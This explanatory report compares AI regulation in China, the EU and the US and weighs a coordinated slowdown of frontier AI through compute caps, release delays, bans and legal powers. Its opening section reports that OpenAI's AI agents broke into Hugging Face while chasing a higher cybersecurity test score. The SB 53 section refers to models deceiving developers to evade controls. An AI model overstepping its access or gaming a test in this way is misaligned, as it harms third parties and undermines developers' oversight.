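# AI governance in China, the European Union and the United States, and the prospects for a shared slowdown

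## What a shared slowdown would mean, and who would have to take part

China, the European Union and the United States regulate artificial intelligence (AI) under different laws and fund it in different ways. Nearly all the companies that train the most capable models are based in these three places, so any attempt to slow the technology down raises the question of who else would join. The idea of a slowdown reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2026 the heads of some AI companies took up a version of the idea.

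A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast developers produce more capable AI. A halt is a slowdown that stops a defined type of development altogether, either temporarily or indefinitely. "Pacing", the term AI companies and the European Commission used in 2026, means slowing work on frontier models without stopping it. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, so the models that qualify change every few months.

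Most people who want a slowdown think that AI is gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The fear is of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,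 signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

Some opponents think a slowdown is impossible. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) recounts that critics of the July statement called it naive about China and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Amodei had earlier made a similar argument about a full stop, saying that rival countries would build the technology anyway and that trillions of dollars of capital made stopping difficult. Other opponents think a slowdown would be wrong even if it were possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented.

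### Four things that "slowing AI" can mean

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, researchers and money to train an AI model. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called the trained weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. Proposals called slowdowns target different items on this list.

**Delaying a release** holds back weights that already exist and the revenue they would earn. The developer keeps its chips, power and researchers at work, and can use the unreleased model to help build the next one. Rivals can't use the model for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. A release can also come in two steps. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1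 Pro* (2026). Between those dates Moonshot could still have switched the model off. Afterwards it was an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and nobody can recall. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of such models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A regulator can therefore hold back an open-weight model only before its weights are published.

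**Delaying a training run** takes effect earlier, before the more capable weights exist. OpenAI's pause in July was a delay of this kind. A delay temporarily keeps chips, electricity and researchers' time out of the run, but the company can still use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and its researchers may find better methods that let the run get further once it starts. A three-month delay therefore probably sets progress back by less than three months, though it's hard to say how much less.

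**Capping compute** limits the processing power that goes into a model. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, in its training run. It can be estimated roughly from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The French company Mistral trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). One such chip manages at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so all 4,000 running at full speed for two months (about 5.2 million seconds) would perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the run reached 20 to 40 percent of full speed, a plausible range, the model took between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI puts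 GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶, though it marks the second figure as speculative.

A compute cap is attractive because it acts on chips and electricity, which are bulky and comparatively easy to find. But models trained with very different amounts of compute can be about equally capable. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's capability index and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok 3, which appeared four weeks later, scored 138.7 but took nearly ninety times as much compute, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have blocked it but not DeepSeek-R1.

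Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, were poorly suited to this shift. Caputo was writing when the gains from scaling up pretraining seemed to be stalling, but the argument holds even if those gains continue, since a developer can scale up both pretraining and compute at the time of use. The effect of compute at the time of use is now large. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, for about ten times the cost per task. A cap on training alone would not prevent a model from being run at the higher setting.

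**Banning a class of system** affects money and researchers first, because investors won't fund what nobody may legally sell and staff can't openly do the work. The best-known candidate is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A ban can also control when systems are developed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when "AIs above a specified capability level are developed" within a jurisdiction, which lets development below that level continue. The threshold is the weak point, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before some version of the model exists. In practice, a ban has to rely on something measurable beforehand, usually compute.

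### Who builds frontier models, and how far apart they are

The three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. When Artificial Analysis revised its main index on 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. In Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, although Epoch also lists Google DeepMind's models under Britain.

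China has more contenders than the United States and no settled leader. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the companies closing in, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts a changing group of dozens. An American government could achieve most of a slowdown at home by dealing with three companies, while a Chinese one would have to hold back a whole field whose leader keeps changing.

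Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier vary with who measures the gap and how. Until the summer of 2026, American policymakers were reassured by estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

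Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, and the headline in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, which looks too short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. By that method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

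Some estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are percentages, which are less useful. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best models at 2.7 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. Stanford's number comes from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* That scale has no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in a hundred.

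The gap tends to be wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, moving 60 percent of it to private questions or answers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. But the October revision also added more science, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak. It scored 34 percent on a set of research tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test in the index, it beat every American model. Three months is therefore about the lowest current estimate that the evidence supports, and eight is still defensible. These figures all cover released models, and Raschka adds that companies may have reached the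 same scores earlier in private.

Europe is much further behind. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index used until late October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 and a preview of Mistral Large 4 38. The Mistral model ranked 64th of 225. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) lists Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as the companies whose open models scored higher. Mistral claimed a clear lead in overall performance only over American and European open-weight models, but it called Large 4 "state-of-the-art among open models" for work in cybersecurity, finance and law.

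### Where the chips and data centres are

The hardware is distributed differently across countries. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and Google designs its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and its own factories, but American and Dutch export restrictions keep those factories from getting ASML's best machines. The United States has the largest share of the world's AI data centres, China the second largest, and the European Union far less than either. According to The Next Web's account of the Stanford report, China is ahead on energy infrastructure, and the number of AI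 researchers moving to the United States has fallen steeply.

A cap on compute would need different participants from a ban or a release delay. Europe plays only a small part in building frontier models, but its cooperation would matter a great deal because ASML is based there. Taiwan and South Korea, which are outside the three systems, would also have to cooperate.

### When one of three producers stops

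A slowdown is hard to confine to one country because other countries have their own AI ecosystems, meaning developers, funders, customers, regulators and courts that can carry on when another country's stop. A California court can bind OpenAI but not Moonshot. Europe has a small ecosystem of its own. Mistral pitched its new model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, as Nolan wrote in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026), and those businesses can run it on their own servers. If the American companies stopped selling, they could switch to Mistral's less capable model. Mistral would still want Nvidia's chips for its next model.

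Suppose three producers, A, B and C, are improving at the same speed. B is three months behind A, and C is a year behind A. If A stops for twelve months, B reaches A's old level after three months and keeps going. At the end of the year, A has given up twelve months of progress, but the best model in the world is only three months behind where it would otherwise have been. If B or C stopped alone, there would be no delay. When the leader stops, the delay equals the length of the stop or the leader's lead over the next producer still running, whichever is shorter.

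The example assumes that B's speed doesn't depend on A, but it might. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If B has been learning from A in that way, it will slow down once it catches up, because it will have no better model to copy. But if A's customers and investors move to B, B will speed up.

The measured gaps suggest that a company or country that stopped alone would gain only limited time. One point separates Anthropic from OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index, so a stop by either company would gain almost none. A stop by every American developer would gain about three months on Raschka's figures and about eight on CAISI's, plus any lead the companies are keeping private. According to Fudan University's summary of one laboratory's proposal for a pause, a single company's pause "would accomplish much less", so frontier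 companies in several countries would have to suspend work at the same time, with some way for each to verify that the others had done so. Formal models of racing also raise the question of whether anyone would agree to go first.

Who has to take part also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If A and B both stop for twelve months, C spends the year catching up and the frontier stays where it was, even if C never joined the agreement. Over three years, C would pass them both. A short slowdown could therefore work with only the American and Chinese developers, but a long one would also need Europe and anyone else with the chips and money to train frontier models.

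## The United States: few federal rules, several state laws

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires an American AI company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. California and New York have laws written for frontier models, but neither sets up an approval process. Yet in June 2026 the federal government took Anthropic's two newest models off the market for eighteen days, using export-control powers that Congress created to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Who in the United States could slow AI down therefore depends on these older powers as well as on the AI laws.

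### Federal policy since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order had required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a training run.

In July 2025 the administration published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which aimed mainly to build data centres faster, sell American AI abroad and remove regulation. The plan also assigned work to CAISI, the testing centre that later measured DeepSeek's lag. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models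 for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. CAISI was not created by statute, and it cannot require companies to submit models or block their release.

### Preemption: the attempt to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, but an agency can do so only under authority Congress has given it. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pass such a statute for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans were circulating similar language in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

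Trump then tried to get around Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states on that list. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law, and it's right on the main point. The order can make a state law expensive to keep, but the law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. The best-known court fight is over Colorado's law, which covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending and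 has little to do with frontier models.

The administration has also asked Congress to override state AI laws. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which Congress has not enacted. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, as a concession to the states' defenders, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

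Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard and toughen oversight. Trump can veto any such bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal standard probably needs his agreement. For now, federal law does not preempt California's or New York's frontier AI laws.

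### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. An earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024.

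**Who is covered.** A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Grok 4 is above the compute threshold, which leaves out some other capable models, such as Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek-R1, that are well below it.

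Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do if so, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed type. The listed types include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played in them.

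Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It isn't clear that the July break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. This requirement applies at an earlier stage than most of the others, because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen.

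The state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

SB 53 does not let California officials block or delay a model's release. The law could still cause a delay, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If that framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, releasing such a model breaks the law. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company determined to release a model could change its framework first, or release the model and pay the fine.

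### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban on deployment, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

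New York's law still sets a tighter reporting deadline than California's, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states had a bill with a clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but neither state's final law includes that clause.

### The June order and the eighteen-day ban

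Federal policy shifted in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that set up government testing of models before release. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, decides which models count, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. NIST has only a consultative role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

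Every step is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, but Trump shelved it out of concern for innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a legal think tank. The center also doubts that the government can do the testing well, because the administration has cut a third of the staff at the federal cybersecurity agency, one of the three bodies in charge.

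Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version on sale to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Under American export law, giving them access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had warned that users might get around the models' safeguards, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

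On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported the company's objection that this kind of access process shouldn't "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a full release.

Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now had, in effect, a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every company that might decline a "voluntary" request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar case from the right. "De facto licensing" fairly describes those weeks in June and July, except that licence applicants normally know the rules. The administration finished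 its testing framework in August but didn't publish it. On 9 September a coalition ranging from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen asked Trump to release it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

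Both interventions held back releases, one by eighteen days and the other by about twelve, but neither ordered a stop to training. RANE thought that even these delays threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an opening in foreign markets. The Anthropic directive could also have affected development if it had lasted, because the company's foreign researchers had lost the right to use its best models.

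### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). The accord calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which means that no court can enforce it.

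Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to build on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group coordinates federal policy and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Trump gave it no stated powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon decides which AI it buys. The force could therefore put pressure on a company through its members, but its stated goal is to keep America leading the world in AI.

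### A bill to ban superintelligence

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill goes much further than the preemption drafts and, unlike the state laws and the June order, would restrict AI development itself.

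The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. In practice, this list matters more than the definition of superintelligence, because regulators can look for these traits in weaker models as warning signs. But traits that appear early enough to be useful warnings may already be present in products on sale. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, made this objection in November, arguing that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The sponsors could respond by setting a threshold for each trait that no current model reaches, but someone would then have to measure the traits reliably, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the thresholds.

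Casar has since named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It might be easier to defend because it would restrict how AI companies do research and leave ordinary products alone. It would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need to look inside companies to see how much of the research AI systems were doing.

The original bill has little chance of passing soon. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. They would also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Less sweeping bills probably have better prospects. The Center for American Progress mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power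 to restrict a model, subject to court review.

### Lawsuits and informal requests

States can also act without new AI laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. California sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

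These suits could have more force than SB 53, which provides for fines, because state consumer-protection laws generally also allow injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. An injunction in the ChatGPT cases would probably change a product already on sale. In the California case, the break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a judge might require better containment before the company runs such tests again, which would slow development somewhat. But these cases can take years, OpenAI can appeal or settle, and a judgment against OpenAI would not stop Anthropic and Google from continuing.

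The federal government can move faster by asking companies to act voluntarily. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found, and said these posed no immediate danger to the public. The NSA used the same approach in the early 1980s, when it persuaded some American academics to submit cryptography papers for voluntary review before publication.

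On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause, and there is no public sign that the request stopped the research, though it may have affected who sees the results. The request shows that officials are willing to ask for a halt in one field of research well before there is a product to withhold. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected that slowing the research at home would be a mistake because discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

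### Could a president order a halt?

The legal case against a halt by presidential order is strong. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute authorising it, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The Brennan Center agrees that only Congress can create and fund an independent body to license models. The classic precedent is from 1952, when President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. More recently the Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. In February 2026 it ruled that the president's emergency economic powers did not allow him to impose tariffs.

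Free speech law is a further obstacle. American courts very rarely let the government forbid a publication in advance, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. An order against publishing research on how to train models would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an order against a large training run, which looks more like industrial activity.

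The June directive, however, got results within hours. Export controls are unusually hard to challenge in court, because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary review of agency decisions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the same controls could apply to any future frontier model that raised national security concerns. A president could also disrupt training by barring foreign nationals from a company's unreleased models, since many of the researchers at American AI companies are foreign. But the power covers exports, so it gives the government no obvious way to stop American employees from training a model in the United States.

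The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden used for his reporting rule, comes closer to giving a president power over training. It lets a president require companies to put defence orders first and, in some shortages, allocate scarce materials. A president could perhaps claim so many chips for government work that too few remained for a training run. No president has used the act this way, and a judge would have to accept that preventing a frontier model from being trained promotes the national defence.

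A president could therefore probably keep a particular model off the market for several weeks, but lawfully halting training across the industry would require an act of Congress. Companies might still obey a legally weak order. The Brennan Center notes that developers who defy the government fear legal and financial retaliation, and points to the Pentagon's decision in February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. Companies that challenge the government in court can win, however, and a federal judge found that label unconstitutional.

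Other governments would also find it hard to rely on a halt that rested on one president's order. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule on his first day, and he or a successor could end a halt just as quickly. China and the European Union would have reason to ask for a statute before they slowed their own companies in return.

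## The European Union: the AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act, a kind of statute that the US federal government lacks, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine the developers of frontier models and demand that they withdraw a model from the European market. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The powers mainly affect the release of models, and lawyers disagree about whether they also cover what a company does in its own laboratory beforehand. The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could be the first case to test this.

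### Rules for uses and rules for models

One part of the Act sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, are legal if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. Companies that run chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine. Most other uses carry no new duties. The power of the underlying model makes little difference here, so a simple program that ranks job applicants falls into a higher risk category than a frontier model that plans holidays.

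The other part covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. It contains the rules that matter for slowing frontier development. Negotiators wrote most of it after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm across the EU, have further duties. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on models.

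### The compute threshold and the duties above it

A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed way to measure this, so the law presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Mistral Large 4 is probably just above the European threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 is below it. The Commission can still designate a model like DeepSeek-R1 as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark scores and number of users. It can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

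A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well in advance, so the notification can arrive before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the amount of compute, and the Commission can reject the argument. The company does not need the Commission's permission and can keep training in the meantime.

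Providers of these models have four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering. The systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

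The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. For example, it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signers, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

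The code comes closer than anything else in the EU's rules to a brake on training. Each signer decides in advance what level of risk it would find unacceptable, and promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks stay below that level. But the company that sets the level also judges whether the model has reached it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results, as Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Under the amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the code also has only "limited legal effect",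 and following it does not create a presumption that a company has complied.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start by talking. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with companies the first tool of choice, and keeps the formal powers for cases that talks don't resolve. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches each power to an article of the Act:

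- **Article 91:** the office can demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate a model itself and demand access to do so, which can include access to source code.
- **Article 93:** it can ask a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

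Measures under Article 93 are called "requests", but a provider that refuses one can be fined. For a company with €30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). This exception matters less each year because companies replace their frontier models every few months.

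The staff is small for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late September, *The New York Times* counted about 40 in the AI safety unit. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could report problems that a company's own paperwork leaves out.

### What Brussels could stop, and what would continue

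Suppose an American laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady pace over 100 days. The run passes the European threshold after two days. The laboratory intends to sell the model in Europe, so it notifies the Commission, which has no power to approve or refuse the run. The Act doesn't require approval before launch either, so the model goes on sale in Europe and the United States on the same day.

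The AI Office then tests the model and finds that it gives expert help with biological weapons. It asks for better safeguards, judges them inadequate and asks the laboratory to withdraw the model. If the laboratory agrees, it cuts off its European subscribers and the European businesses that use the model over the internet. Companies that built products on the model have to find another one. If the laboratory refuses, it faces a fine, which it can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice.

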